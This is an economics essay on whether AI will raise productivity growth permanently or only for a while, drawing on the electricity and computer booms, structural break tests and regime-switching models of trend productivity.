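Firms increased their stock of computer hardware by 36 percent a year in the late 1990s, and hardware earned 1.8 percent of national income, so hardware alone added about 0.65 points to annual output growth. Computer makers raised their TFP by 14 percent a year and produced 1.6 percent of output, which added another 0.23 points. About three-quarters of the increase between the early and late 1990s came from using IT and a quarter from making it. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh used a broader measure of income, in which IT has a smaller share, and got a lower total of 1.07 points for 1995 to 1998.

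TFP growth outside the IT-producing industries also roughly doubled in the late 1990s, adding 1.13 points a year, up from 0.51. This increase matters most for a possible growth effect, because it might include firms learning to reorganise around computers, as factories had around motors. It is also the least certain part of the record. Stiroh found that the gains in output per hour were concentrated in industries that used IT heavily, while the economist Robert Gordon attributed much of the improvement to a cyclical boom.

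The two booms also differed in their use of capital. In the 1920s, manufacturers produced more with less capital. Output per unit of capital rose by 52 percent in the ten years after 1919, having fallen by half in the previous forty. In the 1990s, most of IT's contribution came from buying more capital.

### One large gain or one in a series

Many economists read the computer boom as a large level effect because it ended. Productivity growth fell to about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, even as smartphones and cloud computing spread. Nine years of growth at 3 percent instead of 1.5 percent left output per hour about 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, somewhat more than the gain on path A in the worked example.

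The accounting also suggests why the boost to growth had to end. Using IT adds to growth only while firms keep increasing their stock of it. A stock that grows by 36 percent a year multiplies more than twentyfold in ten years, and firms will pay for that only while prices fall quickly and good uses remain.

The same facts can also be read the opposite way. If long-run growth consists of many overlapping gains, like those that Baily and colleagues attribute to the dynamo, the economy has no natural growth rate to return to. The 1.5 percent growth of the 2010s would then be what remained after the gains from IT faded and nothing of similar size replaced them.

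David's long series gives this reading some support. TFP growth in the series had stayed near 1.4 percent for three-quarters of a century, then fell to 0.04 percent between 1966 and 1989, a rate not seen since the middle of the nineteenth century. A fixed background rate should not disappear for two decades. The collapse fits Timothy Taylor's suggestion that only a run of extraordinary inventions had held growth steady.

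The argument can explain almost anything, because fast growth in a decade can be read as the arrival of a new technology and slow growth as a gap between technologies. Some theorists have also shown that a general-purpose technology can renew growth without any surge or slowdown in the statistics, which makes the argument even harder to test with productivity data alone. Still, it matters for forecasters who call AI a level effect. They usually assume that growth would otherwise continue at its old rate, and the record after 1966 gives them less reason to be confident about that.

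A third possibility is that lax competition policy cut the computer boom short. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel argue that "superstar" companies such as Google and Amazon raised productivity as they grew, but were then allowed to control whole sectors and discourage new entrants. If so, the effect of IT might have lasted longer under a different policy. They are also cautious about AI, because the same companies were dominant in it from the start.

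### Adoption lags, and how fast AI is spreading

The adoption lag, the time between a technology becoming available and its widespread productive use, seems to have shortened. Steam took about a century to reach its peak effect. Electricity took a little under 40 years from the first central stations to the productivity surge. Computers took about 25 years from the microprocessor of the early 1970s to the boom of 1995. However, the comparison depends heavily on the starting dates. Counting from the mainframes of the 1950s would give computers a lag of about 40 years, similar to electricity's.

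The comparison of adoption speeds is also unsettled. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5 to 38 percent of factory machine power, whereas computers took about 18 years to make the same increase in their share of equipment services. But David considers motors that drove individual machines the better comparison, because they produced the gains. Their share rose by 26.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share rose by 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997. David called the match striking but warned that such matches in economic statistics are usually just coincidences.

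AI has spread far faster than electricity or computers by the loosest measure, the share of firms using it. In surveys of managers, that share rose from 61 percent in early 2025 to 71 percent in early 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took almost four decades to supply half of factories' machine power.

But those two numbers measure different things. A firm counts as an AI user whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or has one department drafting emails with a chatbot. The electricity figures measure horsepower, so a factory with one small electric motor and a large steam engine hardly raises them. A 1904 survey asking factory owners whether they used any electricity, including for lighting, would surely have produced a much higher figure than 11 percent.

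Firms' reported results suggest that much of their AI use is still light. Many managers in the same surveys saw no change in sales per employee over the preceding three years. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. These surveys don't measure how much work AI does, and a firm could gain from AI without noticing. But if most firms were using AI intensively, more of them would probably see an effect.

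AI use also varies by industry. Syverson reports the highest adoption in information, finance and professional services and the lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Electrification was similarly uneven at first, starting in industries such as printing and textiles, where clean, steady power mattered most.

Cost is another reason to expect intensive use to lag behind casual use. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses research on computer vision, software that interprets images. At the prices of the time, American firms could profitably automate only 23 percent of the vision tasks that the software could do. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, that share reaches about half after ten years, and if they fall by 50 percent a year, it reaches about 80 percent. Language models are improving faster than vision software was, so these shares may be too low for them. Still,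 even if prices fall several times faster than electricity's did, profitable uses would spread gradually over a decade.

David's article also gives a reason why information technologies might take longer to produce gains than motors did. Factories could redesign work when they replaced worn-out buildings, but a company's files, procedures and reporting lines do not wear out, so nothing forces managers to replace them. AI may weaken this obstacle if it can work with messy records and old software, which earlier computers could not easily do. To find out, researchers would need to measure how firms reorganise, since the number of firms with an AI subscription has little bearing on the question.

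### A shorter lag makes a taller and briefer bulge

If adoption follows an S-curve, a one-time gain produces a bulge in growth. Suppose full adoption of a technology eventually raises output per hour by *G* percent. In any year:

extra growth ≈ *G* × the increase in the adopted share that year

The adopted share can rise only from 0 to 1, so the extra growth always adds up to *G*. Faster adoption packs the same total into fewer years. On the standard logistic S-curve, the peak is about 1.1 × *G* divided by the number of years adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 percent. For a 10 percent gain, like the one on path A:

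| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Peak extra growth per year | Years with at least half the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3 points | 32 |
| 20 | 0.5 points | 16 |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 8 |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 4 |

Every row describes the same technology with the same lasting benefit. With a 40-year spread, the bulge in growth would be nearly invisible in noisy data. With a five-year spread, it would add more to growth than the computer boom did and might well convince people that the economy had entered a new era. A large rise in growth is therefore weak evidence of a growth-rate effect if the technology is spreading unusually fast. But such a bulge would be mostly over in less than a decade, so it would become clear sooner whether growth had risen permanently.

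David adds that a technology's effect on TFP growth is largest after adoption passes 50 percent, because each further user saves the same amount, which is a larger share of a total cost that has already shrunk. If adoption follows a logistic curve and the technology cuts costs by 20 percent, the effect peaks at about 53 percent adoption. This fits the surge of the 1920s, since electric motors passed 50 percent adoption around 1919. A small effect at 5 or 10 percent adoption is therefore compatible with either a large or a small effect later.

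For AI, the relevant adoption curve is the one for intensive use. If 71 percent were the true adoption figure, productivity growth would already have peaked and the total gain would have to be small. If intensive use is still at an early stage, most of the temporary rise in growth is still to come, and its size depends on how quickly firms reorganise. The same productivity data fit both cases, which imply very different futures, so a good measure of intensity would help forecasters more than another count of users.

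The table also assumes a fixed *G*, which would rise if AI kept improving while it spread, as motors and computers did.

### Borrowing a number from history

Aghion and Bunel turn the two episodes into a forecast. They compare growth in output per hour during each boom with growth before it:

| Episode | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–32) | 1.4% (1933–38) |
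| IT, United States | 1.4% (1984–95) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–17) |

The difference between the first two columns is 1.3 points for electricity and 0.8 points for IT. They reason that if AI resembles one or the other, it will raise productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for a decade, starting in 2024. They chose that date because electricity's gains came about thirty years after its invention, and machine learning became the main approach to AI in the 1990s.

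Aghion and Bunel forecast a level effect. They expect the extra growth to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, by which time output per hour would be 8 to 14 percent higher. They think AI might also raise growth permanently by helping to produce ideas, but they do not estimate this effect.

The forecast is sensitive to the choice of baseline and dataset. In both episodes, growth was 0.4 points lower after the boom than before it, so measuring against the later years raises electricity's boost to 1.7 points and IT's to 1.2. Syverson's figures show growth of nearly 3 percent during the computer boom, 1.5 points above the following decade, while Aghion and Bunel's show 2.2 percent during the boom. Estimates of IT's boost can therefore range from 0.8 to 1.5 points.

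The technology also did not cause the whole difference. In American manufacturing, only about half of the acceleration was associated with electric motors, and halving the European figure would reduce it to about 0.65 percentage points. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War and reconstruction, but Europe was probably still recovering for part of the 1920s. The IT figure is better supported in this respect. Oliner and Sichel's estimates imply that IT's contribution to American growth rose by about one percentage point between the early and late 1990s, slightly more than the 0.8 that Aghion and Bunel attribute to it.

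A bigger weakness is that the method assumes AI will match past technologies in how fast it is adopted as well as in the size of its gains. Both booms in the table lasted about twelve years, so the gains in level were about 10 percent for IT and 17 percent for electricity. The same gains from AI would add 1.9 to 3.1 percentage points to annual growth if they took five years, and 0.3 to 0.5 points if they took thirty. An annual figure depends on both the size of the gain and how long it takes, and history is a somewhat better guide to the size.

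The thirty-year lag is the least convincing part of the argument. Counting thirty years from the deep learning breakthroughs of about 2012, or from ChatGPT, would move the start of the boom to the 2040s or 2050s. Early American data don't settle the question. Output per hour has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, which is 0.7 percentage points faster than in the 2010s and close to the lower forecast. But the acceleration began when AI investment was still tiny, and Syverson thinks this timing is evidence against AI alone having started it.

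Aghion and Bunel's second estimate, based on which tasks AI can do, has a median of 0.68 points a year and a range from 0.07 to 1.24. The two methods give roughly similar central estimates, which is some reassurance, though the second range is so wide that most estimates would fall within it. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) place Aghion and Bunel near the upper end of the recent forecasts they review, with Daron Acemoglu's 0.1 points at the bottom.

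### Too few episodes for a forecast

Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of sixteen general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet. David and Wright had already criticized such lists in 1999, doubting that history had been long enough to contain so many separate revolutions. Most entries predate productivity statistics, and the later ones overlap in time. Electric motors, assembly lines and the internal combustion engine changed the American economy at about the same time, so no comparison of national growth rates can separate their effects.

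The list also leaves out failures, because economists call something a general-purpose technology only after it has spread through the economy and raised productivity. An average over the list therefore measures how much such technologies add when they succeed, but not how often promising technologies disappoint. In 1960, for example, an investor might have expected as much from nuclear power as from computers.

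There are even fewer past cases for judging whether AI's effect will end. The computer boom clearly ended, though the reason is disputed. Electricity's boom ended quickly in one measure of factory productivity, lasted half a century by David and Wright's account, and hardly appears in the economy-wide TFP trend. The range of past gains also depends on which episodes a forecaster includes. Aghion and Bunel's lower figure of 0.8 points comes from computers. If they had included steam, using Crafts's estimate for 1830 to 1860, the bottom of their range would have been about 0.3 points.

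## Statistical tests for a jump or a change of slope

With so few past episodes to learn from, economists can also test whether the productivity series itself has changed. A lasting change in its trend is called a structural break. A break test compares how well one trend fits the whole series with how well two trends fit, one before some date and one after it. These tests can detect a rise in growth if it is large or lasts long enough, but they give little information about whether it will continue.

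### A trend with a bend in it

The usual equation goes back to Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, who let a straight trend change once, in its level or in its slope. For output per hour it is:

log of output per hour in quarter *t* = μ + β × *t* + θ × D + γ × (quarters since the break) + noise

Before the break, D and the count of quarters are both zero, and output per hour grows at the rate β. After it, D is 1. The coefficient θ measures a jump. If θ is 0.05, output per hour rises by about 5 percent in a single quarter and then follows a path parallel to the old one. The coefficient γ measures a change of slope. If γ is 0.0025, quarterly growth is 0.25 percentage points higher, or about one point a year, through the end of the data.

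θ captures a level effect only if the whole gain arrives at once, and no technology spreads that fast. Path A in the worked example, a 10 percent gain spread over ten years, would appear as two changes of slope: a positive γ at the start and an equal negative one ten years later. For the first decade only the first change has happened, so a positive γ could reflect either a gradual level effect or a growth effect.

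Perron modeled two sudden events, the crash of 1929 as a jump and the oil shock of 1973 as a change of slope, to settle a dispute about whether ordinary shocks to the economy are permanent. A series has a unit root if every shock permanently shifts its level. Perron showed that standard tests cannot rule out a unit root in a series that fluctuates around a trend whose slope changes. Once he allowed for the change, he rejected the unit root for most of his series.

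The dispute matters for productivity because permanent shocks accumulate. A series with a unit root wanders away from any straight line, so a regression on its level can show a change of slope where there is none. Many researchers avoid this problem by testing growth rates, where a jump in the level appears as one unusual quarter and a change of slope appears as a change in average growth.

### Searching for the date

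If a researcher knows the date in advance, the test is simple, and Gregory Chow published it in 1960. One version of the statistic is:

W = N × (S − S₀ − S₁) / (S₀ + S₁)

N is the number of observations. S is the sum of squared errors when one set of coefficients fits the whole sample, and S₀ and S₁ are the sums for the periods before and after the date, each fitted with its own coefficients. W is larger when the split fits better. When only one coefficient can change, a W above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

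Usually nobody knows the date of the break. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out the thresholds for a researcher who calculates W at every possible date and keeps the largest value. These thresholds are much higher because the largest of many values is often high by chance. Hansen's lectures *Structural Breaks* (2012) give 12.16 as the 1 percent threshold for one coefficient, compared with 6.63 for a known date. A researcher who searches for the best date and then applies the known-date 5 percent threshold of 3.84 will find a significant break in roughly 40 percent of series that have none.

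The search normally leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the sample because W is unreliable with few observations on one side. US quarterly productivity data start in 1947, so this rule excludes every date after about 2014. A researcher using the full series could not test for a break at the release of ChatGPT until about 2036.

Jushan Bai and Perron extended the search to several breaks. In one version, the researcher finds the strongest break, splits the sample there and tests each part again. A researcher would need a method like this to detect both the start and the end of a level effect.

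Even the correct thresholds can mislead in short samples. Hansen tested a model that forecasts American GDP growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and letting seven coefficients change. The largest W was 27, just above the 1 percent threshold of 26.72. The p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.106 when he simulated the test on artificial data without a break. He estimated that the break, if there was one, came in late 1980. One method gave a 90 percent confidence interval of 1979 to 1982, while another gave 1981 to 2011, which excludes the estimate itself. *Optimal break tests for large linear time series models* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that relate American output to oil prices, where the standard test mostly finds breaks and a more robust one gives mixed results.

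### The break in American manufacturing

The best-known application to productivity is in Hansen's *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001). He regressed monthly growth in output per hour in durable-goods manufacturing, from 1947 to early 2001, on a constant and the previous month's growth, and searched for a date at which both coefficients changed. The largest test statistic was 20.2, with a p-value of 0.0016, and he was "quite confident" that the series had a break. The evidence pointed to the mid-1990s, with 1994 suggested by some series and 1997 by others. He found no break in the early 1970s, although economists generally date a long productivity slowdown from 1973.

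To include the 1990s, Hansen left out only 5 percent of the sample at each end, so the test covered possible breaks as late as 33 months before the data ended. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, checked whether this had distorted the result by simulating 10,000 series like Hansen's but with no break. At the 1 percent level, the test wrongly rejected stability in 2.3 percent of them. The corrected p-value for Hansen's statistic was 0.97 percent, so his conclusion still held.

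The date of the break is less certain. *US Labor Productivity*, part of the documentation for the break-testing package strucchange, reruns the analysis on the same data. The best single break falls in December 1981, and the best pair in July 1965 and April 1991. A standard score that weighs fit against the number of coefficients very slightly favours no break. The rerun does not directly contradict Hansen, because the package's default setting excludes dates after early 1993. But the case for a mid-1990s break depends on searching close to the end of the sample, where the test is least reliable.

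Durable-goods manufacturing includes computer and chip makers, whose efficiency was rising rapidly in the late 1990s. A break in this series may therefore reflect a boom in IT production and provide little evidence about the rest of the economy.

Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring Structural Change in Dynamic Econometric Models*, developed tests that assume an initial period was stable and check each new observation against it. In the version that strucchange reproduces, the stable period runs from 1964 to 1979 and monitoring starts in 1980. One form of the test signals a change in August 1998 and another in May 2000. If the change came in the mid-1990s, a researcher following the data as they arrived would have waited between one and six years for a signal.

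### Why an S-curve passes for a steeper line

Hansen's test is designed to detect one lasting change in average growth. A level effect that spreads along an S-curve produces almost the same pattern until adoption is nearly complete.

If a 10 percent gain in output per hour spreads along an S-curve, going from 10 to 90 percent adoption in ten years on top of a steady trend, output per hour stays within about 0.5 percent of a straight line with a steeper slope over those ten years. That gap is small compared with the noise in the data. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, an article by Kahn and Rich for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts the standard deviation of quarterly American productivity growth since 1947 at nearly 4 points around an average of 2.3 percent, both at annual rates. Growth was above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters. Four points at an annual rate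 is 1 percent in a quarter, so the noise in a typical quarter is about twice the largest gap between the S-curve and the line.

Output per hour on the S-curve falls below the line only when the S-curve flattens. Five years after adoption reaches 90 percent, the gap is about 3 percent. If quarterly shocks are permanent, they typically move output per hour by about 4.5 percent over five years, which is more than the gap. Detecting the return to the old growth rate takes as long as detecting the rise did, because the change is the same size and the noise is the same.

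Smoothly accelerating growth can also look like a break. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, studies whether global warming is speeding up, which is the same statistical problem. He proves that if a trend curves upwards continuously, a break test will eventually reject a constant slope and return a break date, although no abrupt change occurred then. If AI research were feeding back on itself and growth were rising a little every year, a break test would estimate a single break date, with one steady growth rate before it and another after it.

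Vera-Valdés instead tests for curvature directly, but his two main curves are very similar over the 56 years of data. One has constant acceleration and the other has declining acceleration, yet their curvature terms have a correlation of 0.97. The choice between them barely affects the test but changes the forecast considerably.

### How many years of data a test needs

Suppose the noise in quarterly growth is independent from one quarter to the next, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the researcher knows the old trend exactly. The average of *n* quarters then has a standard error of 4/√*n*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of Δ points at the 5 percent significance level, that rise must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance. This gives:

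*n* = (2.8 × 4 / Δ)²

The waiting times in the table are the author's own calculation, not published estimates. The last two columns change one assumption each.

| Rise in annual growth | Years needed | Years needed if noise is half as large | Years needed if the old trend comes from ten years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 64 | 16 | never |
| 1.5 points | 14 | 3.5 | never |
| 3 points | 3.5 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
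| 5 points | 1.25 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Under the basic assumptions, a test would have had about a 60 percent chance of detecting a boom like that of 1995 to 2004, with 1.5 extra points of annual productivity growth for nine years, before it ended. For Path A, with one extra point for ten years, the chance would have been about 35 percent. If the 0.7-point rise in American productivity growth since mid-2022 were a true change in trend, a test on four years of data would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Syverson (2026) reads the data as a whole and similarly concludes that nobody can yet be certain whether AI is affecting economy-wide productivity, or by how much.

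Noise matters most, because the waiting time depends on its square. The American economy became much steadier in the 1980s. In Hansen's GDP model, the variance of the errors fell from 14.8 to 4.9 around 1983, so their standard deviation fell from 3.8 points to 2.2. If productivity growth is now half as noisy as it was over the whole postwar period, a researcher needs 16 years to establish a rise of 0.7 points. A sample that includes 2020 is noisier because of the pandemic.

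Growth is also correlated from one quarter to the next. If each quarter's deviation carries over by a fraction ρ into the next, the waiting time changes by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.2, the 64 years become 96. Kahn and Rich note that productivity growth typically falls in a recession and rises sharply as recovery begins, which produces runs of bad and good quarters. Measurement errors have the opposite effect, since an overstated level in one quarter makes the next quarter's growth look too low. With ρ at −0.2, the 64 years become 43. Researchers usually correct their standard errors for these correlations, but the correction may not be enough. For his temperature data, Vera-Valdés had to raise the threshold from the usual 1.96 standard errors to about 2.5.

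The assumption of a known baseline is the hardest to defend. If the researcher estimates the old trend from a fixed number of past quarters, the estimate has an error that later data cannot remove. With ten years of baseline data and the full postwar noise, a test never has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise smaller than about 1.8 points. With half the noise, the limit is about 0.9 points, which is still larger than the US rise since 2022.

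A longer baseline reduces this error, but only if the trend was constant throughout. According to Kahn and Rich, American trend growth was close to 3 percent until 1973, then 1.5 percent, then about 3 percent again from 1996, and it has slowed since. A baseline that spans these periods averages over different trends. Kahn and Rich handle this with a regime-switching model, in which trend growth moves between a high and a low state.

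### The Canadian simulations

Van Norden asked how large a change must be, and how long it must last, for a test to find it. He used Canadian output per employee, which grew by about 1.4 percent a year. The standard deviation of its growth had fallen from 3.6 points before the 1980s to 1.7 since. For each case he created 5,000 artificial series with this lower level of noise and raised trend growth at a chosen date. He then applied a second test by Andrews, which works close to the end of the sample. It checks whether the latest errors are unusually large compared with those in earlier stretches of the same length.

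| Rise in annual growth | Time until the test finds it half the time |
|---|---|
| 0.7 points (1.4% to 2.1%) | about 5 years |
| 1.4 points (1.4% to 2.8%) | about 6 quarters |
| 2.8 points (1.4% to 4.2%) | less than a year |

These times are far shorter than 64 years and 14 years, mostly because Canadian noise was lower and van Norden required only a 50 percent chance of detection for them, instead of 80 percent. With his noise level and a 50 percent chance, the formula gives 5.7 years, 6 quarters and 1.4 quarters, close to his results. With an 80 percent chance, detecting a rise of 0.7 points would take between 11 and 12 years even in the less noisy Canadian data. The simulations also made detection easier by supplying the test with the true date of the change.

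The test did worse on real data. Van Norden reran it on every quarterly release of the Canadian figures from 1990 to 2009, as an analyst at the time would have done. Most of the apparent breaks showed up in releases from recessions, and many vanished within a year. Strong evidence for a change in early 1999 lasted until statisticians revised GDP in May 2002, and then disappeared entirely. In other cases, mostly in the 1990s, revisions made several years after the supposed break created the evidence for it.

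The end-of-sample test also assumes that the noise has not changed. This matters for the 2020s because a burst of volatility alone can look like a break. Van Norden had the opposite problem and had to rescale his data, because the lower volatility after 1987 would have hidden real changes.

### Choosing a start date after the pandemic

Tests that search recent American data for breaks at unknown dates mostly pick up the pandemic. *Rethinking Nonstationarity in Time Series* (2025) fits a trend with changes of slope to American GDP and uses an algorithm to date the changes. The algorithm places them at the end of 2007, early 2009, the end of 2019, and the second and fourth quarters of 2020. Three of the five fall within about a year, and the algorithm treats everything from 2021 onwards as one period of stable growth. The paper uses GDP rather than output per hour, but lockdowns distorted both.

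An analyst testing for an effect of AI therefore has to choose a starting date by hand, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose output per hour was 2 percent below its trend in the starting quarter. Catching up over the next four years would add half a point to annual growth, which is most of the 0.7-point increase in the United States since mid-2022. Starting from a quarter when output per hour was unusually high would hide a real gain of the same size.

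The safest way to choose a break date is to use evidence other than the productivity data. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Research Spotlight*, a study by Highfill and Samuels starts in 2022 because mentions of AI took off in Google Trends that year. That choice doesn't depend on what productivity did next, but it marks when the public noticed AI, which was before most firms used it for much. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes older than the spread of generative AI. A test that assumes a break in 2022 could therefore detect a real rise in growth that researchers wrongly attribute to AI.

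Break dates chosen by looking at the series are riskier. Perron treated 1929 and 1973 as given, and Zivot and Andrews objected to that assumption in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. Economists remember those dates because output behaved unusually around them. Someone who notices that productivity has picked up since mid-2022 and then tests for a break in mid-2022 has searched for the date by eye, so the fair threshold is the stricter one for an unknown date.

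Testing again with each new data release also raises the chance of a false alarm. Vera-Valdés repeats his test as each month of data arrives and raises the threshold to account for all 432 tests. He also describes how quickly conclusions can change. Researchers using temperatures up to 2023 found no detectable surge in warming, while others who added one more year and filtered out natural variation reported an acceleration with over 98 percent confidence.

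### A break that ended

The American boom of the 1990s shows how little a sound test may reveal about the future. By 2001 Hansen had good evidence of a break, and van Norden's check later supported it, yet the boom was over by the mid-2000s. The test had correctly detected faster growth, but the data up to 2001 could not have shown when it would end.

Failing to find a second break is also weak evidence that a rise in growth is permanent, because the test takes just as long to detect a fall. If growth is as noisy as it was over the full postwar period and drops back by 1.5 percentage points, an analyst would need another 14 years of data for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

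A rise of 1.5 percentage points in the growth of output per hour would have to last 14 years to be established, and by then it would have raised output per hour by 23 percent. That is more than computers or electricity added, so a one-time gain would be harder to believe. A rise of 3 points would need only three and a half years, and the gain by then would be about 11 percent, an ordinary size for a general-purpose technology. If AI produced a surge that large, break tests would confirm it quickly, but economists would need other evidence to tell whether it would last.

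## Models that estimate trend productivity in real time

Break tests need years of data after a change, but central banks and forecasters want an estimate of trend growth that they can update every quarter. Economists at several Federal Reserve banks produce such estimates with regime-switching models, which assume that trend growth is always in one of two states, high or low, and calculate the probability of each.

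### From growth figures to a probability

*Learning about Regime Change* (Foerster and Matthes, 2021) fits such a model to American TFP from 1947 to 2019. Growth in each quarter is the average rate for the current state, which nobody observes directly, plus noise. The estimated averages for the two states are 0.50 and 1.95 percent a year. The noise also switches between two sizes, with standard deviations of 2.67 and 3.77 points. Each growth state has about a 98.5 percent chance of continuing from one quarter to the next, so it typically lasts 15 to 20 years.

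Each new growth figure changes the probability in two steps. Suppose the last estimate gave the high state a 25 percent chance. The first step allows for a switch since then:

0.25 × 0.984 + 0.75 × 0.015 = 0.257

The second step compares how likely the new figure is in each state. If TFP grew at an annual rate of 4 percent and the noise is the smaller of the two sizes, that figure is 1.76 times as likely in the high state as in the low one. The odds of the high state were 0.257 to 0.743, or 0.35. Multiplying them by 1.76 gives 0.61, or a probability of 38 percent. If TFP did not grow in the next quarter, the probability would fall back to 32 percent.

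For a given level of noise, the multiplier in the second step is:

exp[(high rate − low rate) × (growth − midpoint of the two rates) / noise²]

Growth exactly halfway between the two rates therefore provides no evidence about the state. As in a break test, the strength of the evidence is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so with the larger noise the same 4 percent quarter would raise the probability only to 31 percent. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found that the standard deviation of quarterly growth in output per hour fell from 4.19 points before 1974 to 2.53 after 1995. By this formula, a quarter of fast growth in the late 1990s provided almost three times as much evidence as a quarter with the same growth in the 1960s.

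Even with little noise, it takes years to learn that trend growth has changed. Suppose TFP grew at exactly 1.95 percent every quarter, and the probability of the high-growth state started at 10 percent. With Foerster and Matthes's estimates, that probability would take three years to pass 50 percent and five years to pass 75 percent. When they used only the data available up to each date, their model did not identify the 1990s boom as a high-growth state until around 2000. They also simulated 100,000 quarters in which average growth never changed state, and the estimated probabilities still varied widely.

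The evidence for two states of TFP growth is weak. Average growth in each state has a standard error of about 0.55 points, and a version with a single average fits the TFP data almost as well with three fewer parameters. Foerster and Matthes keep the two states because that version fits best inside their larger model of the economy.

### What wages and consumption add

Kahn and Rich looked for other series that should have the same trend as output per hour. In the standard growth model, workers receive a constant share of output, so pay per hour grows as fast as output per hour. Households also consume a constant share of output in the long run, so consumption divided by hours worked grows at that rate too. A lasting change in productivity growth should appear in all three series, while an error in measuring output may affect only one. For each series, the model is:

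log of the series = shared trend + (sensitivity × shared business cycle) + the series' own noise

In Kahn and Rich's model, the growth rate of the shared trend switches between a high and a low state. They remove the long-run trend from hours worked and use the result as a fourth series to help identify the business cycle.

With data to mid-2002, after six years of fast growth, a model using only output per hour and hours worked put the probability of the high-growth state at about 50 percent. Adding pay and consumption raised it to 97 percent, and adding either one alone also had a large effect. Kahn and Rich later tried adding stock prices, which should respond quickly to better prospects, but this made the probabilities more erratic, even in hindsight.

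The larger model gave more false alarms than the smaller one. The estimated probability of high growth reached 72 percent in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992, but in each case it fell to 10 percent or less once later data were included. False alarms tended to come during recoveries from recessions. The larger model still forecast productivity better, both one and four quarters ahead.

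The method also depends on labour's share of income staying roughly constant. If AI raised output per hour while a larger share of income went to owners of capital, pay would lag behind output, and the model would tend to underestimate the trend.

### The test on data as first published

Statisticians revise productivity figures for years, so testing a model on today's figures overstates how well it would have worked in real time. In an October 2003 draft of their paper, Kahn and Rich reported that their method would have detected the 1990s shift within one quarter, but they had used revised data. For their 2006 article, they collected the figures as they stood each August from 1993 onwards. The article estimates trend growth of 2.9 percent a year in the high state and 1.3 percent in the low state, and dates the switch to high growth to 1997. The probability of high growth rose distinctly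 with the August 1998 data. By August 1999, two years after the switch, it nearly matched the estimate made with hindsight, well ahead of any consensus among economists.

The model was less successful at identifying the end of the boom. From mid-2005 it showed a rising risk of low growth, mainly because pay was growing slowly. Statisticians then revised the pay data upwards. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and put the probability of low growth below 5 percent.

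Kahn and Rich later estimated that the low-growth state had begun in 2004. In *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, Kahn and Rich (2011) describe how the model's estimate shifted towards low growth between June and August 2007, after an annual revision lowered productivity growth for the previous three years. Productivity then grew strongly in 2009, and the estimated probability of high growth rose again until another downward revision in August 2011. By then the data showed productivity growth of 1.65 percent a year since 2004, compared with 3.2 percent in the eight years before.

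| Date of estimate | Probability of high growth | Later estimate of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 (revised data) | 72% | Low |
| 1986 (revised data) | 82% | Low |
| 1992 (revised data) | 67% | Low |
| November 2006 | Over 95% | Low |
| June 2011 | About 60% | Low |
| August 2011 | About 10% | Low |

The table omits the 1998 and 1999 readings, which were correct, because Kahn and Rich published them only as a chart. Even counting those, high probabilities have been wrong several times, and the highest of the wrong ones came about two years after the boom had ended.

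### How slowly forecasters learned

Professional forecasters did no better. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the long-run estimates that forecasters published each year. The Congressional Budget Office expected growth of 1.3 percent in early 1995 and 1.2 percent in early 1997. Its estimate was 1.8 percent in 1999, 2.3 percent in 2000 and 2.7 percent in 2001. Forecasters were just as slow to recognize the 1970s slowdown. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8 percent in 1970 and did not cut its estimate to 1.5 percent until 1979.

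Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces these forecasts closely:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (last year's growth − old estimate)

Under this rule, forecasters take nearly six years to build half of a permanent change in growth into their forecasts. The rule tracks the actual forecasts only if it uses the data available at the time. The official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7 percent in January 1997 and 2.5 percent two years later. Forecasters missed the start of the boom partly because the published data did not yet show it.

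Better statistics would only somewhat shorten the wait for a reliable estimate of trend productivity growth. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, separated the reasons that estimates of the US trend change over time. Data revisions matter and often come several years late, but the largest changes come from later productivity growth.

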